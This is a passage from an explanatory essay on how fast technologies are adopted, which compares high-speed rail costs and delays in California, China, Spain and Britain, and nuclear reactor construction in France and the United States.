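where s is the annual saving, i is the interest rate, d is the annual percentage fall in the machine's price, and P is its price today. Take a machine that costs $100,000 and saves $12,000 a year, with interest at 5%. If the price is steady, the firm should buy at once. If the price is falling by 10% a year, it should wait about two years, until the machine costs $80,000. If the price is falling by 30% a year, it should wait three years, until the machine costs about $34,000. Faster progress can therefore delay adoption.

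But prices fall partly because people buy, so if everyone waits, costs may hardly fall. Early sales of solar panels gave manufacturers experience that made later panels cheaper, but few people would have bought the early panels without subsidies. Governments can therefore change how quickly a technology becomes cheap, so the economic explanation depends partly on policy.

### Why countries differ

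The economic view is better at explaining why technologies spread slowly everywhere than why two countries with access to the same technology adopt it at different speeds. This fits Comin and Hobijn's finding that waiting times vary more between technologies than between countries. Learning rates explain little of the difference between countries, because a solar panel that becomes cheaper to make in a Chinese factory becomes cheaper for most of the world. Yet a home solar system costs roughly three times as much per watt in the United States as in Australia, and the panels account for only a small part of this gap. American installers spend more on finding customers and getting permits.

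Defenders of the economic view reply that a technology can be worth buying in one country but not in another, because demand, population density, wages and industry differ. A railway needs enough people travelling between its stations, and a machine that saves labour is worth more where labour is expensive. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated that the spinning jenny would have returned 38% a year in eighteenth-century England and 2.5% in France, but would have lost money in India. On these figures, French and Indian spinners were right not to buy it. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) dispute the English figure because they found that women who spun by hand earned much less than Allen had assumed.

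This reply is reasonable, but some of these conditions result from policy. Germany is not very sunny, but it took up solar power early because it guaranteed producers a high price. An industrial base also depends partly on what a government bought or protected decades earlier. The economic view also risks becoming impossible to test. David's list of complementary changes includes new regulatory frameworks, so a supporter could count a slow regulator as evidence for the view.

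British factories provide a better test, because they could buy much the same motors as American ones. Many small companies supplied Britain's electricity, and large regional networks developed later than in the United States. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of a national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing used electric power about as widely as American manufacturing did. Part of Britain's delay was therefore institutional, even in the technology that supporters of the economic view use as their main example.

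Britain and America differed more in the benefits they got from electricity than in how much they used it. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, still far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright point to America's supply of high-school graduates and its managers' long experience of high wages. Britain had also lost export markets, and its currency was overvalued for part of the period, so it is hard to say how much of the gap better schools would have closed.

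## High-speed rail: weak agencies, vetoes or missing money?

High-speed rail tests several of the explanations at once. The customer is nearly always a government, each line crosses thousands of properties, and the technology has worked since 1964. Yet countries have paid very different prices for it.

### Six records compared

Each cost in the table is the cost of a recent or planned line divided by its length. Costs are converted to dollars at roughly the exchange rate of the time and not adjusted for later inflation. The last column covers the first line in Japan, France, Spain and China, but High Speed 2 (HS2) in Britain.

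| Place | First line opened | Network, km | Cost per km, $ million | Line used for the cost | Years from decision to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1964 | About 3,000 | 90 | Kanazawa–Tsuruga, opened 2024 | 6 |
| France | 1981 | About 2,800 | 29 | Tours–Bordeaux, opened 2017 | 7 |
| Spain | 1992 | About 4,000 | 20 | Madrid–Barcelona–France, opened in stages to 2013 | 6 |
| China | 2008 | Over 50,000 | 21 | Average for 350 km/h lines | 4 |
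| Britain | 2003 | 110 | 280–320 | HS2, London–Birmingham, estimate in 2019 prices | At least 21 |
| California | None yet | 0 | 130 | Merced–Bakersfield, estimate | 24–26 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Nearly a quarter of HS2's route is in tunnels, and the Japanese line crosses mountains with heavy snow. China has lower wages, and French trains reach city centres on old tracks, which avoids building the most expensive kilometres. The British and Californian estimates also include trains and large stations, which the French figure mostly leaves out.

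The cost of the Merced–Bakersfield line is still hard to excuse. The route crosses flat farmland without long tunnels, yet it would cost more than six times as much per kilometre as the Spanish line. Inflation since the Spanish line opened might explain a factor of about 1.5.

The short times in the last column leave out years of earlier planning. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *A European High-Speed Rail Network*, found that lines in the European Union took about 16 years on average from the start of planning to the first trains.

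### California from 2008 to 2025

California's legislature created the High-Speed Rail Authority in 1996. In November 2008 voters approved Proposition 1A, which gave the Authority $9 billion in bonds towards "Phase 1", a line from San Francisco to Los Angeles and Anaheim. The measure required a railway that could run between San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2 hours and 40 minutes and operate without a public subsidy, according to the Senate Transportation Committee's *Review of the California High-Speed Rail Authority 2026 Draft Business Plan* (2026).

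News reports give the original price as either $33 billion or $45 billion because the two estimates covered different railways. The Authority's 2008 business plan put Phase 1 at about $33 billion. The $45 billion figure, which appeared in the official voter guide, came from a 2006 estimate for the whole 800-mile system, including later branches to Sacramento and San Diego. Many accounts, including the Senate committee's, have since applied it to Phase 1, and CBS News' *California High-Speed Rail Authority CEO Ian Choudri resigns amid scrutiny* treats the two figures as a range. The right comparison for today's Phase 1 estimate is $33 billion, or roughly $50 billion at 2025 consumer prices.

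The Authority had about ten employees when the bond passed. It left most of the planning and engineering, and much of the supervision, to consultants.

In 2009 and 2010 the federal government awarded the project about $3.5 billion. Most of this was economic stimulus money that California had to spend in the Central Valley by September 2017. The Authority therefore signed its first construction contract in 2013 and broke ground in January 2015, before it had bought most of the land or settled how to move the pipes and cables in the way. Contractors charged for the time they spent waiting and for redesigned structures. In 2018 the State Auditor blamed large overruns and delays on this early start and on poor contract management. The Authority did not give its builders the last parcels of land for the first 119 miles until 2026.

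It also had to deal with 80 bodies along those 119 miles, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Revised Draft Business Plan* (2026). They included 31 utility owners, 22 irrigation districts and similar agencies, and three freight railways, as well as cities, counties and state and federal agencies. If each had an independent 95% chance of acting on time, the chance of all 80 doing so would be under 2%. Most did not object to the railway in principle, but they had their own technical standards and little reason to hurry.

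Opponents also sued. Cities south of San Francisco challenged the route in 2008. In 2013 Kings County and two residents persuaded a judge that the Authority's funding plan did not comply with Proposition 1A. The ruling held up bond sales until an appeal court reversed it in 2014. Bakersfield sued too, and the Authority agreed to study a different route into the city. The Authority won most of its cases, but it had to keep redesigning and defending a project it was already building.

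Environmental review took much longer for the whole line than for the part under construction in the Central Valley. The Authority reviewed Phase 1 in sections. It approved Merced–Fresno in 2012 and Fresno–Bakersfield in 2014, so most of the delay in the Central Valley came after the main reviews there had finished. It approved the last section, Los Angeles–Anaheim, only in the autumn of 2026, according to Mass Transit's *CHSRA appoints interim CEO amid Ian Choudri’s resignation*.

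The Authority's plans changed repeatedly. In 2011 its estimate for Phase 1 reached $98 billion, and the next year it cut this to $68 billion by proposing to share existing tracks near the cities. In 2016 it planned to link the Central Valley to San Francisco first, by 2025, for $20.7 billion. In 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom gave priority to a line entirely within the valley, from Merced to Bakersfield, which the Authority then expected to cost $20.4 billion and open in 2028.

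Federal support depended on who was president. The first Trump administration cancelled a $929 million grant in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it and awarded another $3.3 billion. In July 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled roughly $4 billion that California had not spent. The Authority had repeatedly missed deadlines for buying trains, according to Scripps News' *Head of California high-speed rail agency resigns amid travel expenses scandal*. California sued to keep the money, then dropped the case in December 2025.

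The federal government had also argued that trains would not run between Merced and Bakersfield by the end of 2033, citing the project's inspector general. The inspector general's office (OIG-HSR, 2025) replied that federal officials had mischaracterised several of its conclusions. But a year later it too concluded that service would probably start after 2033.

### The position in late 2026

The Authority's board approved its latest business plan on 1 June 2026. The Authority now expects Phase 1 to cost about $126 billion, including $35.7 billion for Merced–Bakersfield, where it plans to start service in 2032 or 2033. It has finished 81 of the first 119 miles of guideway, the bridges and embankments that will carry the track.

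The $126 billion is for a smaller project than the one voters approved. *High-Speed Rail Draft 2026 Business Plan* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) found that the Authority's February draft assumed a single track for 144 of the first segment's 162 miles, simpler stations, and a terminus about six miles short of the planned one in Bakersfield. High-speed trains would also share more existing track near Los Angeles and south of San Jose. The Authority lowered its own budget further by assuming that other bodies would pay for $9–12 billion of the work, though this doesn't reduce the total cost to the public.

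The Authority says Phase 1 would cost $231 billion without the reductions in scope and other design changes. Some reports give the cost as "between $126 billion and $231 billion", but these are estimates for two different designs, not a range for one. The Authority warns that the $126 billion estimate could rise by about 10% if the legislature does not change several laws, including those on permits and moving utilities.

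The inspector general, Benjamin Belnap, reported on the final plan on 31 July. According to KPBS's *New report warns High-Speed Rail’s funding could run dry by 2027* (2026), he considered September 2034 the appropriate start date for service between Merced and Bakersfield, though he thought even that was probably too early. He also found that the Authority could run out of money as soon as December 2027 unless it borrowed, and that it had left $3.6–6.6 billion of financing costs out of its estimate for the line. The Authority said some of these criticisms came from differences of interpretation.

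With those financing costs, Merced–Bakersfield would cost $39–42 billion. The Authority has secured about $39 billion, but much of it will arrive too late. The state has promised $1 billion a year until 2045 from its auctions of permits to emit greenhouse gases, if the auctions raise enough. The Authority expects to have received only about $25 billion by 2032, so it has to borrow against the later payments.

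Construction Dive reports that borrowing would require the state attorney general's approval and a new law to protect the auction revenue. Streetsblog California's *The death of California high speed rail is greatly exaggerated again* (2026) argues that construction need not stop in 2027, because the Authority could also find other funding or bring in private partners. But the legislature has been reluctant to help. Only one of the measures the Authority wanted in 2026 became law, according to Yu's *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026).

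The Authority's management is also in doubt. In January 2026, OIG-HSR's *Procurement on the High-Speed Rail Project* (2026) found that the Authority's purchasing generally complied with state law but needed stronger controls, because it planned to buy nearly $13 billion of goods and services within two years. OIG-HSR's *Status of Recommendations* (2026) reports that by March the Authority had fully carried out only five of the inspector general's recommendations and had done nothing about four whose deadlines had passed.

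The chief executive, Ian Choudri, resigned on 28 October after the inspector general found $592,000 of improper travel payments to consultants. The sum is trivial compared with the railway's cost, but nearly 60% of the payments investigators reviewed lacked the required advance approval. The state's finance director took over temporarily.

At about the same time, the Authority ordered its first three trains from Siemens, half the number it had originally planned. In mid-November it had still laid no high-speed track but expected to begin soon, according to Streetsblog California's *Friday's Headlines* (2026). The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will inherit the decision on borrowing. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Action Items* (2026) reports that supporters of the railway have asked him to make utilities move their equipment faster and to make the highway department help with road crossings.

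### How China built so much so quickly

China approved a national plan for fast passenger lines in 2004 and opened the Beijing–Tianjin line, its first to run at 350 kilometres an hour, in 2008. The 1,318-kilometre line from Beijing to Shanghai followed in 2011 after only about three years of construction, but officials had argued over the route and its technology since the 1990s.

*China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), a World Bank study, attributes much of the low cost to standard designs and a large, steady programme. About four-fifths of the Beijing–Shanghai line, for example, is on bridges, which cost more than embankments but take less farmland and avoid hundreds of separate road crossings. Temporary factories along the route cast concrete beams, mostly 32 metres long, and special vehicles carried each one along the finished viaduct to the next gap.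 At that length, the line needed around 30,000 nearly identical spans. Suppliers could afford specialised machines because they expected to use them again on other lines.

A single client, the Ministry of Railways, planned the network and ran the trains. It built most lines through joint ventures with provincial governments, which often contributed land as their share of the capital. State-owned banks lent most of the rest. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government spent more on railways to stimulate the economy, and annual investment in them roughly tripled between 2007 and 2010.

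The railways' liabilities had reached about 6 trillion yuan, more than $800 billion, by the mid-2020s. This total includes ordinary railways, and some of the borrowing paid for valuable assets. Beijing–Shanghai is profitable, but many lines in poorer western provinces do not earn enough to repay their loans. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the network as it stood in 2015 returned about 8% a year to the economy, counting benefits such as time saved. Lines that opened later serve fewer people and may return less.

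Residents in the path of a new line could dispute their compensation but could rarely stop construction. Local governments could requisition farmland from village collectives, and until 2020 national law capped the main compensation at 30 times the land's average annual output, far below what the land could be worth to a developer. But protest sometimes worked in rich cities. In 2008, Shanghai residents marched against an extension of the city's magnetic levitation railway, and the government shelved the project.

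The ministry also supervised its own safety. On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then showed an occupied track as clear. Government investigators blamed the equipment's defective design, poor checks before it entered service, and staff mistakes. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, had already lost his post over corruption. After the collision the government temporarily stopped approving new lines, ordered safety inspections and reduced speeds. In 2013 it abolished the ministry and gave safety regulation to a separate body. Construction then resumed on a large scale, so a separate safety regulator did not prevent rapid building.

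### Spain and Britain

Spain shows that a democracy can build high-speed rail cheaply. The government decided on a line towards Seville in 1986 and opened it in 1992, in time for a world's fair. Spain has since built the longest high-speed network in Europe. A public company, now called Adif, manages most of the work and uses similar designs from one project to the next. Experienced public engineers supervise the contractors, as they do on Spanish metro projects.

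Spain also acquires land differently from California. Once a railway project is approved, Spanish law lets the state take possession quickly and settle price disputes later, so an owner can win more money without delaying the line. Spain had EU funding too, receiving nearly half of the €23.7 billion that the European Union granted to high-speed rail from 2000, according to the European Court of Auditors.

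Low construction costs did not always make the lines worthwhile. Many carry few passengers compared with those in France or Japan, and in 2020 Spain's independent fiscal authority questioned whether further expansion was worth the money. Some projects were also slow. Water kept entering the Pajares tunnels in the north, which delayed their opening until 2023, nearly twenty years after work began.

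Spain has had serious accidents as well. In 2013 a train took a bend near Santiago de Compostela at more than twice the speed limit and crashed, killing about 80 people. The full automatic braking system did not cover the bend.

Britain has a strong central government, but HS2 is one of the most expensive railways in the world. In 2012 the government approved a Y-shaped network linking London with Birmingham, Manchester and Leeds. It cancelled most of the Leeds branch in 2021 and the Manchester branch in 2023, leaving 225 kilometres of line between London and the Birmingham area. In 2013 the budget for that section was £21.4 billion in 2011 prices, or about £25 billion in 2019 prices. By early 2024 HS2 Ltd, the public company building it, estimated £49–57 billion in 2019 prices. In June 2025 the government admitted that trains would not run by 2033, the latest target.

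Parliament authorised the section through a dedicated Act, which overrode the ordinary planning system. The bill still took more than three years, and committees heard objections from people along the route. The House of Commons alone received more than 2,500 petitions. Ministers and Parliament added tunnels and deeper cuttings to protect the countryside, particularly in the Chiltern Hills. Courts rejected the main legal challenges.

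HS2's chairman, Jon Thompson, said in 2024 that even with the Act, the company had needed 8,276 further consents from other public bodies. He complained particularly about a shelter, costing over £100 million, to protect rare bats from trains. Natural England, the government's wildlife adviser, replied that it had not required that structure. Whoever was right, the third explanation fits this case to some extent, because the adviser is responsible for wildlife but not for the budget.

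Weak management also contributed. A government review by James Stewart, published in June 2025, criticised ministers and HS2 Ltd for starting construction before the design was mature, and for contracts that left taxpayers with most of the risk of overruns. The original specification called for speeds of 360 kilometres an hour or more, which required a straighter route and made it harder to avoid hills and villages. HS2 Ltd shows that a large agency is not necessarily capable, as it had over a thousand staff, many of them well paid.

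### Which delays each explanation predicts

If weak agencies are the main cause, projects should go wrong even after they have permission and money. California's first 119 miles fit this well. The Authority had approved the environmental reviews and had federal money, but it signed contracts without having the land it needed. HS2 fits too, since its costs kept rising after Parliament approved it.

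If vetoes are the main cause, delays should cluster where an outsider can refuse consent, even when the builder is competent and has money. The best example is the magnetic levitation line that JR Central, a profitable private company, is building from Tokyo to Nagoya. Only about 9 of its 286 kilometres pass beneath Shizuoka prefecture, but the governor refused for years to allow tunnelling there because it might drain water from a river. The company gave up its 2027 opening target, and in 2024 expected to open in 2034 at the earliest. In California, slow agreements with utilities probably did more damage than lawsuits, which suggests the number of consents matters even when few people oppose the project.

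The economic explanation predicts that governments will build first where many people travel between large cities a few hundred kilometres apart. This fits Tokyo–Osaka and Paris–Lyon, and partly explains why most American states have no high-speed rail. It does not easily explain California, where the state's High-Speed Rail Authority calculates that the economy along the route is two to three times the size of the one along Paris–Lyon–Marseille.

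Unsteady funding is another possible cause of delay. If so, we would expect short, disconnected sections, contracts timed to grant deadlines, and pauses when governments change. California has had all three. Its 2008 bond covered barely a quarter of the expected cost of Phase 1, and nobody had committed the rest. Successful countries usually made the money hard to withdraw. In Japan, Shinji Sogo, the head of the national railway, sought a World Bank loan for the Tokyo–Osaka line partly because it would commit the government to finishing. The line cost almost twice its original budget, and Sogo resigned before it opened, but it opened on time. French law can make funding a condition of approval. In 2016 France's highest administrative court annulled the approval of a line to Limoges partly because the state had not explained how it would pay.

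But a shortage of cash cannot explain most of California's delay so far. By April 2026 the Authority had received $19.3 billion and spent about $14.8 billion. The expected cost of Merced–Bakersfield rose by 75% between 2019 and 2026, and its opening slipped by at least four years, while the Authority still had money to spend. High inflation explains some of the cost increase, but not the late land purchases. Uncertain funding did do harm, however. The stimulus deadline pushed the Authority to build too early, and without a commitment to the whole line it could not offer contractors a long programme of work like China's.

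HS2 is further evidence that a lack of money is not the main cause. The government paused work at London's Euston station in 2023 to save money, which probably made the station more expensive. But it kept paying for most of the route, and the estimates still more than doubled because the design was unfinished and nobody controlled the contracts well enough.

Funding matters most for the part of California's railway that nobody has started. On the Senate committee's figures, Phase 1 would still be $87 billion short in 2045, and better staffing or permitting alone would not close that gap. But the gap is partly due to high costs. The $39 billion the Authority has secured is about $49 million per kilometre of Phase 1, which is more than the French, Spanish and Chinese lines in the table cost per kilometre, although California's mountains would require more tunnels than most of those lines did.

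## Nuclear power: why France built quickly and the United States did not

In the 1970s France and the United States built much the same kind of reactor, and the French design came from an American company. France connected 58 of these reactors to its grid between 1977 and 1999, and they came to supply nearly 80% of its electricity. American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. Most American buyers were private companies, so poor government purchasing cannot be the main reason why the United States built more slowly, though private utilities can be unskilled customers too.

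### How France built its reactors

France's first commercial reactors used a gas-cooled French design. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned electricity monopoly, preferred the American pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The CEA, the government's nuclear research agency, wanted to keep the French design. EDF won the argument in 1970. By 1976 it had settled on one type of reactor from one supplier, Framatome, which built under licence from the American firm Westinghouse.

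France had therefore done much of the preparation before March 1974, when Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the plan that made the programme famous. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled, and under the plan France would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. Orders then continued at five or six reactors a year, according to *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009). EDF ordered the reactors in series and allowed design changes only between series. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that engineers who suggested clever improvements were told, "OK, put it on file, this will be for the next series."

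EDF managed construction itself, with thousands of its own engineers, and could borrow cheaply because the state backed it. A small group of state engineers, most of them from the same elite schools, held the senior posts at EDF, the CEA and the ministry, which made it easier for these organizations to agree. The safety regulators belonged to the same circle. Grubler found no recorded case between 1970 and 1999 of the regulators acting independently of the bodies promoting nuclear power.

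Local people could object at a public inquiry, but its findings did not bind the government. Years of demonstrations did succeed at Plogoff in Brittany, where President François Mitterrand dropped a planned plant in 1981. Elsewhere the programme continued much as before.

### How the United States licensed its reactors

The United States had dozens of nuclear utilities, four main reactor suppliers and many engineering firms that designed the rest of each plant. Two plants with the same reactor could have different buildings, pipes and control rooms, so the regulator had to examine each plant separately.

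An American utility first applied for a construction permit, often with only a preliminary design, and opponents could ask for a public hearing. It then built the plant while its engineers finished the design. Before it could start the reactor, it needed an operating licence, which gave opponents a second chance to intervene, so a finished plant might never open. At Shoreham on Long Island, the county refused to help plan for an evacuation, and in 1989 the utility gave up a completed reactor that had cost more than $5 billion.

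The rules also changed while utilities were building. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, a federal court required the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, to carry out full environmental reviews. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the ruling affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing.

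Some of the new rules corrected dangerous omissions. Designers had paid no attention to earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled much of the safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, an accident that experts had considered extremely unlikely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, responded by adding requirements, including for plants that were nearly complete.

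### What reactors cost and how long they took

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) contains the largest collection of cost data. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide. It uses *overnight cost*, which excludes interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight.

| Country | Average building time, years | Earlier overnight cost per kW | Later overnight cost per kW |
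|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| France | 6.5 | €920 (finished in 1980) | €2,200 (finished in 2000) |
| Japan | 4.1 | $1,300–2,400 (mostly started in the 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (started from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | 4.9 | $3,500 (started in 1972) | $1,760–2,060 (started 2008–2013) |

All costs are in 2010 prices. The building times and French costs come from *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013). The other costs come from Lovering and colleagues' data, as Pielke reports them, and leave out Japan's very expensive first demonstration reactors.

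Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected this in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, pointing out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the national utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Koomey and colleagues also objected to including small American demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose falling costs are weak evidence about plants many times larger.

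*Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a second critique by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, points out that the original paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 26 and 28 in different places. Some were unfinished at the time, so their costs were probably estimates. In the critique's own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%.

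Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler had written the earlier studies that the paper criticised, and two of the paper's authors worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power. The complaint that the data were secret no longer applies, because the institute offers them for download with its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

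If the Korean figures are roughly right, reactors need not become more expensive. But a government that starts a programme should still expect costs to rise, because they did in most of the countries in the data.

### Why interest matters

The critics' main objection was to overnight cost itself, because a utility starts paying interest years before it can sell any electricity. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost C per kilowatt. If its builder spends this evenly over T years and borrows at an annual rate r, compounded continuously, the total by opening day is

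C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 8% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $5,000 costs about $6,150 in total if construction takes 5 years and $8,390 if it takes 12. The longer construction time raises the total by more than a third and increases interest's share of it from 19% to 40%.

Low interest rates can make up for a lot of delay. At 4%, the plant that takes 12 years to build costs $6,420, only slightly more than the one that takes five years at 8%. EDF had this advantage, whereas American utility bonds paid more than 14% in 1981. Part of that rate only compensated lenders for inflation, so the real cost of borrowing was lower. State backing also transfers the risk of a failed project to taxpayers rather than removing it.

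Interest accounts for an average of 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor, according to a figure Gilbert and colleagues cite. Overnight cost excludes interest, so it is useful for finding out why construction itself became more expensive, but it is a poor guide to whether a utility should build a reactor.

### What drove up American costs

A design change costs much more once construction has started. Suppose a new rule requires a pipe to pass through a steel beam. An engineer can easily add a hole while the beam is still on paper. If the beam is already in place, engineers have to work out whether it can take a hole, and if it can't, they may have to redesign the whole run of pipe. Meanwhile, other crews wait, on a site that may employ 5,000 people. In a 1980 survey cited by the Institute for Progress, workers on nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools,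 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one common American plant design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor design stayed the same, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, and 28% from the equipment, materials and labour that went into the plant itself.

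The government database behind the figures lists new safety rules as only one of several causes of the 72%. The others are the way owners and designers reacted to those rules, too little time between engineering and construction, and low morale. Managers could have avoided some of these problems by finishing the design before they started to build.

The researchers attempted a more exact estimate only for the containment building, the thick shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. They attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site. The Institute for Progress presents this as the share of the whole plant's cost increase that came from regulation, but the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the total. Safety also influenced changes to the design, so its share of the building's cost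 increase could be higher than 30%.

The same research found that productivity fell much faster at nuclear sites than in the rest of American construction. The volume of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Lovering and colleagues, cited by Pielke, found that plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before it. This comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect, because plants begun in the early 1970s and still unfinished in 1979 were already slow. St. Lucie 2, a reactor in Florida, was under construction during the accident but took only six years to build.

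**Standardisation.** Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the costs of all four of the most common American reactor designs rose as utilities built more of them, even though repeating a design should save money. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel offer a likely reason. They compared American and French reactors and found savings only when the same engineering firm built the same model again. In the United States, different firms often built plants around the same reactor, so they gained little from each other's work.

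They put the saving on a firm's second reactor of the same model at 12.4%. But they estimate that 1% more experience lowers costs by 0.124%, which by the usual formula implies a saving of only about 8% each time experience doubles. Both savings are small compared with the increase in American costs. Standardisation probably helped more by shortening construction, since countries that built fewer models at once finished their reactors sooner, and shorter construction was associated with much lower costs.

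Utilities that did their own engineering, as EDF did, also paid about 23% less than those that hired another firm to manage the work. This supports the argument, made about public works, that buyers need their own experts, and suggests that it applies to private companies too.

**Demand and interest rates.** American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for decades before the 1973 oil crisis, but by less than 3% a year in the decade after it. Utilities that had ordered reactors because they expected demand to double no longer needed them, and high interest rates made the reactors expensive to finish. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

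The worst losses were in Washington State, where a group of public utilities started five reactors. Their expected cost rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The group finished one of the five and defaulted on about $2 billion of bonds in 1983.

France misjudged demand as well. In 1973 its planners expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF kept ordering reactors and ended up with more than it needed. It promoted electric heating, exported about a fifth of its nuclear output, and by the early 1980s owed nearly twice its annual sales. France built quickly partly because the state could ignore signs of weak demand that a private company could not. Many American cancellations were probably sensible, even though they look like failures of deployment.

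### French costs rose too

France had nearly all the institutions that critics of the American system recommend, but its reactor costs still rose with each series, according to the figures in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012).

| Series | Reactors | Period of construction | Average months to build | Cost per kW, thousands of 1998 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (900 MW) | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
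| CP1 (900 MW) | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 (900 MW) | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 (1,300 MW) | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 (1,300 MW) | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 (1,500 MW) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler inferred these costs from EDF's total annual spending because EDF kept the accounts for individual reactors secret. In 2012 France's national audit office published costs for pairs of reactors. Using those figures, *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* concluded that earlier studies had overstated the increase, and that costs had fallen with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

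Koomey and colleagues distrust the audit office's figures, partly because the figures omit €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used EDF data to add back the engineering costs and found that overnight costs still more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. French costs rose substantially on either set of figures, but much less than American ones. The dispute is mainly about whether French costs also rose within a series of reactors.

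Grubler blames most of the increase in costs on choices that had little to do with safety. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to replace American components with their own, and the CEA wanted a French design. After 1981 EDF also stretched out its last projects to keep its workforce employed. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put more weight on safety. They found that costs were higher when a country had accumulated more nuclear patents, and argue that most nuclear innovation makes reactors safer.

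The N4 reactors are the hardest case for an institutional explanation. EDF, the same state-owned customer, built them with an industry that had not yet had a long break, but it gave up a proven design. Despite its other advantages, the reactors took twice as long to build as the first series and had design faults and problems with their digital controls.

### What France lost between 1990 and 2007

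EDF began building the last N4 reactor in 1991 and did not start another reactor in France until December 2007. The new reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, was France's first EPR, a large new design that combined French and German requirements. EDF expected to finish it in 2012 for €3.3 billion in 2005 prices. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024 and reached full power a year later. The audit office put its total cost at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest, which the original estimate left out.

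In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former car industry executive, reviewed the project for the government and blamed unrealistic early estimates, poor project management and a widespread loss of skills. EDF had started construction with much of the detailed design unfinished, and contractors later had to redo welds on the main steam pipes. The Institute for Progress points out that the authorities also introduced new requirements while manufacturers were making the large components. The industry and its regulators took years to agree on how to apply them.

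During the gap, France lost welders, engineers and suppliers who had done the work recently. EDF had already stopped resisting design changes, a shift Grubler dates to Boiteux's departure, first as chief executive in 1979 and then as chairman in 1987. The regulator became legally independent in 2006, and in 2008 it halted some of the work at Flamanville for a few weeks over the quality of concrete and steelwork. The regulator's independence slowed construction, but few people would want to give it up.

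Comparing France with China roughly separates the difficulty of the EPR's design from the effect of France's lost practice. China began building two EPRs at Taishan in 2009 and 2010, and each took about nine years. The project's cost rose from about 50 billion yuan to 85 billion, according to Liu's Harvard seminar *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. The EPR was evidently difficult even for a country that was building reactors constantly. But France took nearly twice as long, probably in large part because it had not built reactors recently.

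### Vogtle

The United States had an even longer gap. The only two American power reactors started and finished this century are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Construction began in 2013, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The original estimate was $14 billion, and the final cost was about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt. Pielke puts the overnight cost, which excludes interest and other financing costs, at $10,800 per kilowatt, so financing made up almost a third of the total.

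Vogtle is a useful test of whether licensing causes delays, because its owners did not have to go through the old two-stage process. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, which lets a utility build a plant and then operate it without a second full hearing. Vogtle's owners applied for one in 2008 and received it in 2012, and most of the delay came after that.

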